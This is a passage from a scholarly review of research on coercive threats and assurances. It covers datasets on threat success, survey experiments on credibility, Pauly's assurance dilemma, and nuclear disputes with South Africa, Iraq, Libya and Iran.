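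Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. Haun counts an attempt as successful if the target gives up most of what the coercer originally wanted, even after heavy bombing, as long as the coercer does not go to full-scale war. On this definition NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo succeeded, as did 43 of his 77 cases. The rate drops to about 40 per cent if he requires the target to give in before the coercer uses more than exemplary force, and rises to 71 per cent if he counts any case in which the great power achieved its main aims, including by invasion. Sechser, unlike Haun, treats partial compliance as failure.

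| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 threats by any state | full compliance | 41% |
| Sechser | 163 threats by the bigger military spender | full compliance | 36% |
| Haun | 77 disputes between great powers and weak states | most aims met without full-scale war | 56% |
| Haun | the same 77 | most aims met with at most exemplary force | about 40% |
| Haun | the same 77 | most aims met by any means | 71% |
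| Haun | 30 American disputes among the 77 | most aims met without full-scale war | 60% |

Haun and Sechser also chose their cases differently. Haun started from a list of international crises, while Sechser searched many sources for explicit threats. When Haun compared his 77 cases with the 66 threats by great powers against weaker states in Sechser's earlier doctoral data, he found only 20 in common. The two scholars agreed on the outcome of 16 of those, so they disagree much more about which disputes to count than about how particular disputes ended.

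Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats became less effective after the Cold War because new technology, contractors and borrowed money had made war less costly for the United States. She reasoned that a threat shows little determination if carrying it out would cost the government little. She found that American threats succeeded in 55 per cent of cases during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, but she had only 19 cases, so a few different judgements could have changed the result.

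In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser questioned three cases that Chamberlain had counted as Cold War successes. The United States had supposedly sent China a nuclear threat through India's prime minister in 1953, but he denied passing it on. Mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks that had invaded Jordan in 1970. North Vietnam signed a ceasefire after the American bombing of December 1972, but it had accepted an almost identical text three months earlier. Recoding these cases lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent and almost eliminates the decline that Chamberlain wanted to explain.

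### Threats are not issued at random

Even with an agreed definition, the success rate of threats would not measure how well strong states coerce, because governments choose whom to threaten and targets often give way before they are threatened. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with its neighbours and gets its way in 60 without an explicit threat, because its neighbours know what it could do. It makes threats in the other 40, where its opponents are more stubborn, and succeeds in 14. A weaker state also has 100 disputes, gets its way without a threat in 10, and makes threats only in the five most promising of the rest, succeeding in three. The strong state's threats succeed 35 per cent of the time and the weaker state's 60 per cent, close to the rates in Sechser's data, but the strong state gets its way in 74 disputes and the weaker one in 13.

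These numbers are invented, but Fearon has shown that a similar problem arises in deterrence crises. A defender's visible commitment to an ally may be associated with failure there, because only unusually determined attackers challenge it. A weak state that has already held out against a great power's diplomacy may also be unusually determined. Sechser excludes implicit demands, so his count omits those that succeeded quietly. Public news sources of the time documented more than 90 per cent of his episodes, so he has probably also missed some private threats that the target obeyed without publicity. Both gaps would make failures look more common than they are.

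Insincere threats have a similar effect. Haun argues that great powers sometimes make a demand they expect the target to refuse, because the refusal helps them justify war both at home and at the United Nations. He thinks this was part of the American purpose in the 1990 ultimatum to Iraq. If so, Iraq's refusal served an American aim, though it counts as a failure in a dataset of threats.

The data also omit threats that governments dropped because the target would not have believed their promises. Most of those threats would probably have failed, but nobody has a list of them, so it is hard to say how far they would offset the quiet successes.

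The datasets are also limited because they record what targets did but not what they believed. A refusal looks the same in the data whether the target thought the threat was a bluff, found the demand unbearable or expected the coercer to punish it anyway. Sechser records the issue, the use of force and the degree of compliance, but not whether the coercer offered any assurance or kept it. Haun's coding of Iraq in 2002 shows how much this omission can hide. He counts the case as a success for American coercion because he judges that Saddam Hussein met the United Nations' demands on weapons of mass destruction, even though the United States invaded Iraq the following March.

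## How strengthening a threat weakens the promise (2013–2025)

From 2013, some scholars studied what targets believe, which the datasets of threats could not show. They ran experiments asking people what they expected a coercer to do, and later read the internal records of governments that had received threats. Their main finding was that some of the things that make a threat convincing also make the promise not to punish harder to believe.

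### Extreme means, extreme ends

A credible threat may not be enough to coerce a government. In *The Credibility Paradox*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2013) pointed to studies in which governments were less likely to comply after terrorist attacks, particularly when more civilians had died, even though such attacks leave little doubt that a group can kill again. He thought that people judge a group's aims by its methods. If the methods are extreme, they assume the aims are too, and conclude that no concession will satisfy the group.

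He tested this on a national sample of adults. Joseph Young describes the experiment in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* Respondents read about a group that had captured some Americans and promised to lay down its weapons if some of its members were released from prison. In one version the group left the hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them. Respondents who read that the hostages had died were 20 per cent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale, and 23 per cent more likely to think that it would keep fighting after it got its prisoners back.

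Killing the hostages therefore raised *k*, the chance that the target will suffer even if it complies. Abrahms treats the inference from means to ends as a bias, but the experiment cannot show that it is one. A group that kills captives may well be more likely to break its word, and the respondents had little other evidence to judge by. Young points out that many groups that use terrorism, including al-Qaeda, do have extreme aims, and that Americans surveyed after the attacks of September 2001 may react to terrorism differently from other people. One of his readers added that a government may refuse to concede to killers for reasons unrelated to their promises, such as the fear of encouraging imitators. That could explain why governments refuse, but not why respondents expected the group to go on fighting.

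Cebul and colleagues objected that, on Abrahms's account, a coercer could never strengthen its threat by escalating without weakening its promise. They also wanted an explanation that would hold for a target that makes no psychological mistake.

### Power and a record of restraint

Cebul and colleagues' explanation starts from military power. A coercer that would probably win a war is more willing to threaten one, and it will be just as willing next year, after the target has complied. Power therefore raises both *d*, the chance of punishment for defiance, and *k*, the chance of punishment after compliance. They did not predict which would rise more. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who argued in 1992 that Mao Zedong stopped believing American promises of restraint after American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950. The advance showed that the United States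 was ready to fight, but it also convinced Mao that a war with the Americans was coming whatever he did, so he had little to gain by staying out.

Sechser had argued that weak states fight strong ones to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which the target expects intolerable demands however it behaves, so it keeps what it has for as long as it can. A government with this motive would refuse to comply even if it had no reputation to protect.

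A strong coercer can hardly make itself weak to be believed, but it can build a reputation for restraint by keeping coerced bargains and making no further demands on those who complied. This record is evidence that its ambitions are limited. A coercer that expects to make demands of others also has reason to value this reputation, which it would damage by exploiting the present target.

Evidence that a coercer has limited ambitions does little to solve a commitment problem, because any government in its position would be tempted to break its promise. Cebul and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but say that a record of limited ambitions could still lead the coercer to keep its word if losing that record would hurt it enough.

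Their historical example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and later bound Germany to a series of treaties. They credit him with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. The example is mixed because Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and the French did not regard Bismarck as restrained.

A reputation for restraint also differs from a reputation for honesty. A government caught bluffing has lost some credibility for its threats, but it may have kept every agreement it made. Cebul and colleagues therefore expected a record of restraint to strengthen the promise without weakening the threat.

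### An experiment with 1,028 Americans

In March 2018 they tested these ideas on a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans, after registering their predictions. Each respondent played an adviser to the president in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the uninhabited Diaoyu islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku. China's president says he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over, but that he will take "more active measures" if the Americans refuse. Advisers explain that this means harassing American patrols to drive them out of nearby international waters.

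The researchers then randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and that China either had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it. They chose how firmly the United States should resist, on a four-step scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than a hundred Americans died. They also rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later if the United States conceded.

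The table shows how far the average answer moved in each case, before any adjustment for the respondents' age, politics and so on.

| | China is the stronger side | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's promise | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Belief in China's threat | +0.40 | no change |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable, as the theory predicted. It still made respondents more willing to give in. Cebul and colleagues explain that this happened because power raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the promise. The median respondent thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so that belief had plenty of room to rise. They suspect that when a target already takes the threat for granted, more power would do little to make the threat more believable but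 would still make the promise less believable.

A record of restraint strengthened the promise without weakening the threat. After adjusting for other influences, the researchers estimated that such a record made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. The effect did not depend on whether China was the stronger side.

These results fit the formula from the first section surprisingly well. Under that formula, resistance should depend on the gap between *d* and *k*. If we treat the steps of the scales as rough measures of probability, Chinese superiority widened the gap by about 0.22, because *d* rose by 0.40 and *k* by 0.18. The record of restraint widened it by about 0.34, entirely by lowering *k*. In both cases, willingness to resist fell by about 85 per cent as much as the gap widened.

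The averages also imply that respondents thought conceding would do very little to prevent further Chinese pressure. Those who read that China had pressed Vietnam for more rated the chance of Chinese pressure at about 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4 if the United States refused, and about 2.3 if it conceded. Among those who read that China had kept its word, both ratings were close to 2. The question about conceding covered any later date, which would tend to raise the ratings. Still, even when China had kept its word, respondents had scarcely any reason to expect that compliance would end the pressure.

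### How much the experiment can bear

The effects are modest. Knowing which side was stronger explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in respondents' belief in the promise. This is also the most fragile of the effects the researchers predicted, and the one that sets their theory apart from older work on power and threats. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) applied a strict correction for having run several tests. The effect then narrowly missed the usual standard of significance without adjustment for respondents' characteristics (p = 0.067) and met it with adjustment (p = 0.027). The effects of restraint remained clearly significant after the correction, which the researchers consider unnecessary because they had registered their predictions.

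The wording of the scenario probably contributed to the restraint result. Respondents in the less favourable version read that Vietnam had expressed "skepticism that China will ever be satisfied with a compromise accord", which nearly gave them the answer to the question about the promise. A real government seldom receives such a plain summary of its opponent's character, and it may also doubt that its own case resembles the earlier one.

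Another difficulty is that, in the printed questionnaire, respondents chose how to respond to China and explained their choice before they rated the threat and the promise. Some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify the choice. Cebul and colleagues used a statistical analysis to separate the paths by which power influenced the choice, and found that the weaker promise pushed respondents towards resistance while the stronger threat pushed them harder towards compliance. That analysis assumes that the beliefs came before the choice, but the overall effects of power and restraint do not depend on this assumption, because the researchers assigned both at random.

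The respondents were also members of the public answering questions about an imaginary crisis. The islands belonged to an ally and would have meant little to most of them, giving them up would not have weakened American forces, and the punishment was harassment at sea. Cebul and colleagues think officials would reason in the same direction, perhaps more strongly, because experienced people look further ahead. To check, they repeated the analysis on just under 300 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. A record of restraint had a larger effect in this group. The effect of Chinese superiority on willingness to resist was no longer distinguishable from zero, but this was mainly because the group was small, since the estimate had hardly changed (−0.16 instead of −0.18). Age and a college degree are also only a rough substitute for experience in government.

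Cebul and colleagues conclude that the United States struggles to coerce others because of its strength. Their experiment does not establish this, because power increased compliance in it. The conclusion depends on their conjecture about targets that already believe the threat, which they did not test. Better support comes from Sechser's finding that coercers with larger budgets than their targets fail more often, though this comparison has selection problems.

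### The assurance dilemma

Reid Pauly named this trade-off between threat and promise the assurance dilemma. He set out the theory in an article about bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024), and then at length in a book, *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025). The dilemma resembles the older security dilemma, in which a state arms itself for defence and thereby alarms its neighbours. That state may mean no harm, but a coercer has announced that it does, and it needs the target to believe that the harm depends on what the target does.

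The trade-off can be gradual, as when growing power makes a coercer both more able to carry out its threat and less afraid of the consequences of breaking its word. It can also appear suddenly, when the coercer takes a step that removes its control over the punishment. Schelling's driver who goes too fast to stop makes a convincing threat, but a coercer in that position is unable to spare a target that has complied.

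The argument that assurance is automatic assumes that the coercer is one actor who wants a single thing and would gain nothing by punishing a target that has given in. Pauly thinks many coercers don't fit this description. Some are insincere and use diplomacy as cover for an attack, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept its diplomats negotiating in Washington after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of the target. When Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, to deter others from taking hostages.

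A target can seldom rule out that a coercer is insincere, and an insincere coercer would want to do little about that. Pauly is more interested in coercers who would prefer to stop once they get what they asked for, but who punish the target anyway or cannot convince it that they won't.

### Too many demands

A coercer often has several quarrels with the same government. If it threatens the same punishment over each of them, a target that concedes on one issue may be punished just as severely over the others. Pauly calls such demands entangled, and traces the idea to Schelling's remark about his children, who ignored his threats once he was already angry about something else.

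Suppose a coercer wants a government to give up a weapons programme, a loss of 30 to the government, and to share power with its opponents, a loss of 200. The coercer threatens sanctions that would impose a loss of 100, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it will apply them unless the government meets both demands. The government would lose far more by meeting both demands than from the sanctions. If it gave up only the weapons, it would lose 30 and face the same risk of sanctions. It therefore keeps its weapons, and a coercer that looks only at its threat may conclude that it needs more sanctions.

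The coercer would do better to divide the sanctions it already has. If half depend on the weapons and half on sharing power, giving up the weapons saves the government 45 on average, which is more than the 30 it loses. The threat behind the weapons demand is half as large as before, but it now works. Pauly calls this disentangling demands. He adds that it is evidence of sincerity, because a leader has to decide which demands matter most and disappoint the people who care about the rest, and a leader who intended to punish the target anyway would have no reason to do so.

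Later events can entangle demands that had been separated. In 2023 the United States agreed to release 6 billion dollars of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran let them go, and the money moved to a bank in Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, a Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. The United States had a genuine reason, but Iran had given up the detainees and did not get the money.

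### Too many coercers

Coercers recruit allies to make their threats more severe, but the allies may not want to stop when the coercer does. Pauly calls an ally who would settle for less than the coercer a "partner" and one who would demand more a "spoiler". In 1757, during the Seven Years' War, the British garrison at Fort William Henry surrendered to the French general Montcalm on terms that allowed it to withdraw. Montcalm's Native allies, who had joined the campaign for plunder and had no part in the terms, attacked the British column as it left. Spoilers can also be part of the coercer's own government. In 2017 the American Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, so a president who promised relief could not be sure of delivering it.

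An example with invented numbers shows how much damage a spoiler can do. Suppose a target would lose 100 if punished and 30 by complying. Alone, the coercer has a 90 per cent chance of punishing defiance and a 10 per cent chance of punishing compliance. It then recruits an ally that has a 70 per cent chance of attacking whether or not the target complies. For simplicity, assume that the ally decides independently and that the target loses 100 whether one or both attack.

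| | d | k | (d − k) × L | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercer alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 80 | complies |
| Coercer with the hostile ally | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 | defies |

The ally makes the coercer almost certain to carry out its threat, but it ruins the bargain because it affects *k* far more than *d*. The target has more reason to fear the coercer but gains less by surrendering.

Pauly's remedy is to manage the spoilers by buying them off, keeping them out of the negotiations or taking away their power to act alone. This works better if the target can see it happening, because a government learns more from overhearing the coercer restrain an ally than from anything the coercer might tell it directly. Secret talks can also keep potential spoilers away until the two sides have reached an agreement. This helps because an agreement is easier to prevent than to undo.

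### Admitting too much

Some demands require the target to confess, as when a government that gives up an illegal weapons programme has to admit that it had one, and may have to reveal suppliers, sites and past lies. The coercer may sincerely promise not to punish, then learn something that changes its mind. Pauly says that the coercer has "private information from themselves", since it can't know in advance how it will react. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, another scholar of nuclear programmes, calls the target's side of this problem the cheater's dilemma, because confessing can deepen the suspicion that it is hiding more.

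A coercer can show the target what it has already discovered, so that the target can admit that much without adding to the case against it. Interrogators do the same with careful suspects, who confess only to what the interrogators can already prove. But a target that knows exactly what the coercer has found also knows what it can go on hiding, and the coercer may expose its spies by sharing the evidence.

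None of the three remedies requires the coercer to become weaker overall. Together with the finding that a record of restraint left belief in the threat unchanged, they suggest that the assurance dilemma is a strong tendency that a careful coercer can partly avoid. The remedies reassure a target that fears punishment just after it complies, but they do little for one that has to disarm and worries about the next ten years. Pauly recognises this distinction and argues that fear of immediate punishment matters more, because a target that expects it has no reason to comply, whereas a target may accept some risk that the coercer will return later.

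Pauly also differs from Cebul and colleagues on this point. They regard the commitment problem as an extreme form of the general difficulty of giving assurances, while he regards assurance as one kind of commitment problem, concerned with punishment for the present dispute. The disagreement affects advice to coercers. Sechser recommended compensating a target for the reputation it loses by yielding, but Pauly objects that a payment does nothing to remove the target's suspicion.

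A state that gave up its means of attack would ease its adversaries' suspicion but also remove its threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries if artificial intelligence gave it a decisive advantage over them. One possibility is what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample on its adversaries. These guarantees suit a state that wants only to reassure. A state that also wanted to make demands would need a guarantee that ruled out attacking those who complied but left it able to attack those who refused.

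### Threats and assurances in American strategy

Pauly believes that governments neglect assurance in practice as well as in theory. He counted the threats and coercive assurances in eighteen editions, from 1987 to 2021, of the American National Security Strategy, a public statement of the government's aims. On average, the documents contained thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

The count is good evidence of what officials think worth writing down, but weaker evidence of what targets believed. By Pauly's definition, every coercive threat implies an assurance, even if no one states it. The documents are also meant for allies and the American public, who might see a list of promises to adversaries as weakness. A target would learn more from the terms of a particular demand and from what happened to the last government that accepted such a demand.

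### How much assurance is necessary?

Pauly writes that some coercive assurance is always necessary, but he does not claim that the target must be certain. He treats every concession as a gamble, and a government will take a riskier one to avoid a harsher punishment, as the formula also implies.

A very severe threat can win some compliance without any deliberate assurance. According to Pauly, Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon in 2003, after the United States had invaded neighboring Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. He notes that Iran's concessions were only partial, that some of the work continued in more deniable forms, and that its leaders then began to seek assurances. His account is reasonable, but no case could count against the theory if every target that complied without a deliberate assurance were assumed to have perceived an implicit one. To test the theory,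 scholars have to establish what the target believed about the promise separately from what it did.

Pauly found twenty-one attempts to stop a nuclear programme with threats of sanctions or force, and judged that fifteen (71 per cent) won concessions. He had expected most to fail, because coercers are usually much stronger than their targets, the targets are frightened, and the demand is to give up a source of security. He attributes the high rate partly to the inventive ways coercers gave assurances, but adds that the rate itself is not evidence for or against his theory.

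Pauly's success rate isn't comparable with Sechser's 36 per cent, because Pauly counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a partial or temporary one, while Sechser counted only full compliance. Four of Pauly's fifteen successes involved West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for protection and had little reason to fear that it would attack them once they gave in. The United States therefore had to do little to make its promise to them credible.

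The hardest objection is that governments may blame distrust for refusals that have other causes. A government that badly wants a nuclear weapon will refuse to give it up whether or not it trusts the coercer, and complaining of the coercer's bad faith gives it a respectable excuse. Haun's explanation, that strong states fail because they ask for too much, does not depend on broken promises. Pauly accepts that this happens, writing that "targets do not commit suicide for fear of death" when the coercer demands regime change.

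Pauly compares each government with itself at different times. If the demand stays the same and the government moves from refusing to conceding, the size of the demand can't explain the change, so he looks in its internal records for what its leaders then believed about the threat and the promise. Private minutes and recordings are better evidence of this than public complaints. But other things besides the promise's credibility also change over the years, including the leaders, the economy and the neighbours. Pauly also rates that credibility himself, as low, medium or high, when he already knows the outcome, which creates the danger of circular explanation that George warned about.

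Other scholars have had little time to check Pauly's judgements. His curriculum vitae (Pauly 2026) lists one review of the book, in the journal *Global Asia*. He has himself qualified one of the fifteen successes, South Africa's decision to dismantle its bombs from 1989, which he attributes mainly to the approaching end of white rule and the country's leaders' unwillingness to hand nuclear weapons to a black majority government.

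## Four nuclear disputes: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran up to 2026

For years the United States tried to keep South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. None was an ally under American protection, so their leaders had to ask whether giving in would make them safer or more exposed. Pauly studied what these leaders said among themselves before they yielded or refused. The evidence is uneven. Saddam Hussein taped his meetings, and South African officials left files and memoirs, but few Libyan records are available, and what scholars know of the negotiations there comes largely from the Americans and British who took part.

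### South Africa: two quarrels, one set of sanctions

From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It also wanted South Africa to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that governments keep that promise. Many governments were also demanding an end to apartheid, the system under which a white minority ruled and segregated everyone else. In 1977 the IAEA's board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, after a meeting at which every other member condemned apartheid.

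That August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was about to test a nuclear weapon in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador threatened serious consequences, and the Americans offered to show the South Africans photographs of the site. Carter wanted to prevent the test and did not care whether South Africa confessed. "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so," he wrote in the margin of a memo. South Africa called off the test and falsely pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives.

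South Africa's leaders concluded that the pressure would continue whatever they did. Their embassy in Washington reported that American policy had gained a momentum that even Carter would find hard to slow. Andre Buys, who later led the work on nuclear strategy, recalled a choice between ending the programme and building a bomb. "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty," he said. South Africa completed its first nuclear device by the end of 1979.

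In September 1985, as foreign creditors called in their loans, senior ministers and officials reviewed the nuclear programme. They kept the plan to build seven bombs and would not consider signing the treaty. The following year Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto. The act banned nuclear trade until South Africa signed the treaty, but most of its sanctions targeted apartheid. An American envoy told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that signing would not end the wider sanctions without political reform, so in the formula from the first section, *k* was almost as high as *d*.

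F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided to give up both apartheid and the bomb. A year later he met President George H. W. Bush, who listed five conditions for lifting the 1986 act's sanctions. All five concerned political reform, not nuclear weapons. South Africa had met them by June 1991, and it signed the treaty on 8 July. Bush lifted the sanctions two days later.

South African officials also feared punishment for confessing. They melted down the uranium from the bombs, planned to destroy records and prepared to admit only that they had enriched uranium to weapons grade, the purity a bomb needs. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said that the world had just fought Saddam and would have seen South Africa as "another Iraq". The inspectors never asked whether South Africa had built weapons, but De Klerk announced in March 1993 that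 it had built six.

Distrust probably does not fully explain South Africa's long refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reagan made clear to Pik Botha in May 1981 that he would not insist on majority rule, which removed much of the link between the nuclear dispute and the one over white minority rule. Botha still declined to sign. He said the treaty would end speculation that South Africa had the bomb, and that this speculation was a valuable deterrent. Reagan was not threatening him, so the meeting is not a clean test, but it suggests that South Africa wanted the weapon for its own sake. Its troops had fought in Angola, where Cuba had sent soldiers and the Soviet Union had sent weapons.

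The historian Robin Möser found that South African officials had decided to drag out their talks with the IAEA and, if possible, to wreck them. When the government told the agency in 1987 that sanctions stood in the way of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this was at least partly an excuse. But some officials thought a nuclear concession could help. In September 1988 the foreign ministry recommended signing, arguing that the nuclear policy had itself increased the pressure on the country.

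### Iraq: the weapons went and the sanctions stayed

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 without first making a public threat, so Iraq had no demand to comply with. Saddam then put more resources into his nuclear programme and hid it better.

In the crisis over Kuwait, Saddam Hussein did receive demands. George and Simons had little evidence of why he refused them, but American forces captured his government's records after invading Iraq in 2003. In October 1990 he told a Soviet visitor that the Americans would go to war whether he withdrew or not. On 14 January 1991, a day before the ultimatum expired, he told Yemeni officials that he had no guarantees if he withdrew. He was speaking to foreigners whose support he wanted, so he may have been justifying a decision he had made for other reasons.

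After the war the United Nations Security Council demanded, in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, that Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council also promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The promise mattered greatly because Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war. But within weeks Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam remained in power, so disarming would not satisfy him unless Saddam also gave up power.

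Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, many of them in secret, and admitted only what it believed the inspectors already knew. According to Pauly, its leaders feared that a fuller confession would anger their opponents and make it harder for sympathetic governments to defend them at the United Nations. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Assuming he would tell everything, Iraq handed over a mass of documents, and the inspectors then had proof that it had been lying to them for four years.

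As the sanctions continued, Saddam lost faith in the promise. He told his advisers, in a discussion his staff recorded, that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In his view *k* had come to equal *d*. American officials had said much the same in public, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, who in March 1997 rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country.

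In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Saddam let inspectors return. Pauly rates the threat as more credible than before but the promise not to punish Iraq if it complied as hardly credible, so Saddam seems to have yielded to the threat without much assurance. But he had no weapons left to surrender, and readmitting inspectors was a smaller concession than disarming. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the early 1990s.

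Some scholars think Saddam was vague about his weapons because he wanted his neighbours to believe he still had them. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Pauly found no new support for this explanation in the Iraqi records, and it fits badly with Iraq's repeated public statements that it had disarmed. Haun's explanation, that strong states ask for too much, is harder to dismiss. From 1998 the United States openly sought Saddam's removal, and Pauly accepts that the size of this demand also kept him from complying. The evidence that distrust kept him from complying is therefore clearest in the years before 1998, when Saddam and his advisers were still discussing how to get the sanctions lifted.

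### Libya: a frightened government asks for guarantees

The timing of Libya's disarmament seems to show that fear is enough to make a state comply. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, as American and British troops prepared to invade Iraq. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States and Britain offered better relations in return.

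Pauly argues that the sequence of events within those nine months supports the opposite conclusion. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, suspected that the Americans and British meant to disarm him and then attack. The invasion of Iraq and Saddam's capture made the threat more credible but also deepened this suspicion, and he responded to each by asking for assurances.

The American and British negotiators reassured Qaddafi in two ways. They kept the talks secret from most of their own governments so that officials who wanted to overthrow him could not wreck them. According to press reports in 2005, the British had asked the White House to keep John Bolton, a senior State Department official, out of the talks. The negotiators also showed the Libyans what they knew about the country's nuclear program, which made it safer to confess. American and British spies had penetrated the network of Abdul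 Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who was selling Libya centrifuges for enriching uranium. In October 2003 the negotiators used this intelligence to divert a ship to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

The shared intelligence is hard to classify as assurance alone, because a government that learns foreign spies can find its shipments also learns that it cannot finish its programme in secret. The seizure probably made confession less dangerous for Libya and defiance more dangerous.

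Others explain Libya's disarmament differently from Pauly. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. A spokesman for Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, reportedly said in 2003 that Qaddafi had promised to do whatever the Americans wanted, because he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. Martin Indyk, who had negotiated with Libya for the Clinton administration, replied in 2004 that Libya had already offered to give up its weapons programmes in 1999. If Indyk was right, the invasion may have affected the timing of Libya's disarmament more than its willingness to disarm.

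Libya also had economic reasons to settle. Sanctions had kept American companies and equipment out of its oil industry. In September 2003 the Security Council ended the UN sanctions, after Libya had accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and agreed to compensate the victims' families. The American sanctions remained, and a deal on weapons offered a way to remove them. Libya had already seen one concession bring relief, because the coercers had in effect separated the Lockerbie demand from the weapons demand by settling it first.

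Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave the fullest alternative account in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005). They compared three periods of American policy and found that Reagan's air strikes and unilateral sanctions failed, the multilateral sanctions of the 1990s had mixed results, and the secret talks that began late in the Clinton years succeeded. They thought the talks succeeded because the United States sought to change Libya's policies but not its government, matched Libya's concessions with its own, and kept a credible threat in reserve. They also argued that members of the Libyan elite could block foreign pressure or pass it on to the ruler, and that by the late 1990s more of them wanted trade and investment.

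The limited aim and matched concessions in this account serve much the same purpose as assurance, so it only partly conflicts with Pauly's. The domestic explanation differs more, because it implies that Qaddafi was becoming more willing to settle regardless of what the coercers promised. Without Libyan minutes from 2003, scholars cannot tell whether he gave in because he trusted the promise more or because he wanted the bargain more.

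### What happened to Qaddafi, and what North Korea made of it

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces threatened to retake the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorised member states to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft began bombing his forces in March, and NATO soon took command. In April the leaders of all three countries wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck his convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

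Pauly writes that the United States and Britain reneged on their bargain. They could answer that they intervened because of how Qaddafi treated his own people, and that the bargain never entitled him to crush a rebellion. But in 2003 he had feared that they would disarm him and attack him later, and they did. His programme probably would not have produced a bomb by 2011, since Libya had barely begun to assemble its centrifuges. A government with a more advanced programme could still take the case as a warning, because it would be giving up a weapon that might prevent such an attack. It would face the same difficulty as the target in the earlier example that hands over its main weapon.

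North Korea's government publicly drew that lesson. In March 2011, days after the bombing began, its foreign ministry said that the Americans had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, the state news agency named Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers who had died after giving up their nuclear programmes. In 2018 Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament. A North Korean vice foreign minister rejected the comparison, and President Donald Trump made matters worse by saying that the United States had gone into Libya and "decimated" Qaddafi.

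These statements do not show that Libya's fate determined North Korean policy. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the intervention in Libya, and Libya's example gives it a respectable reason to keep weapons it may want anyway. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) notes that Iran made a nuclear deal four years after the intervention, so careful diplomacy can overcome even a bad record.

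### Iran from 2003 to 2025

Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 without any assurance from the United States. When a reporter asked what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, a senior American official replied, "Take a number." He was threatening Iran without telling it how to avoid attack. Iran still agreed with Britain, France and Germany that October to suspend uranium enrichment and admit more inspectors.

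Iran is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the claim that coercion always needs assurance, because it suggests that a severe enough threat can make up for a doubtful promise not to punish after compliance. But the threat did not end the programme, and Iran was enriching uranium again by 2006.

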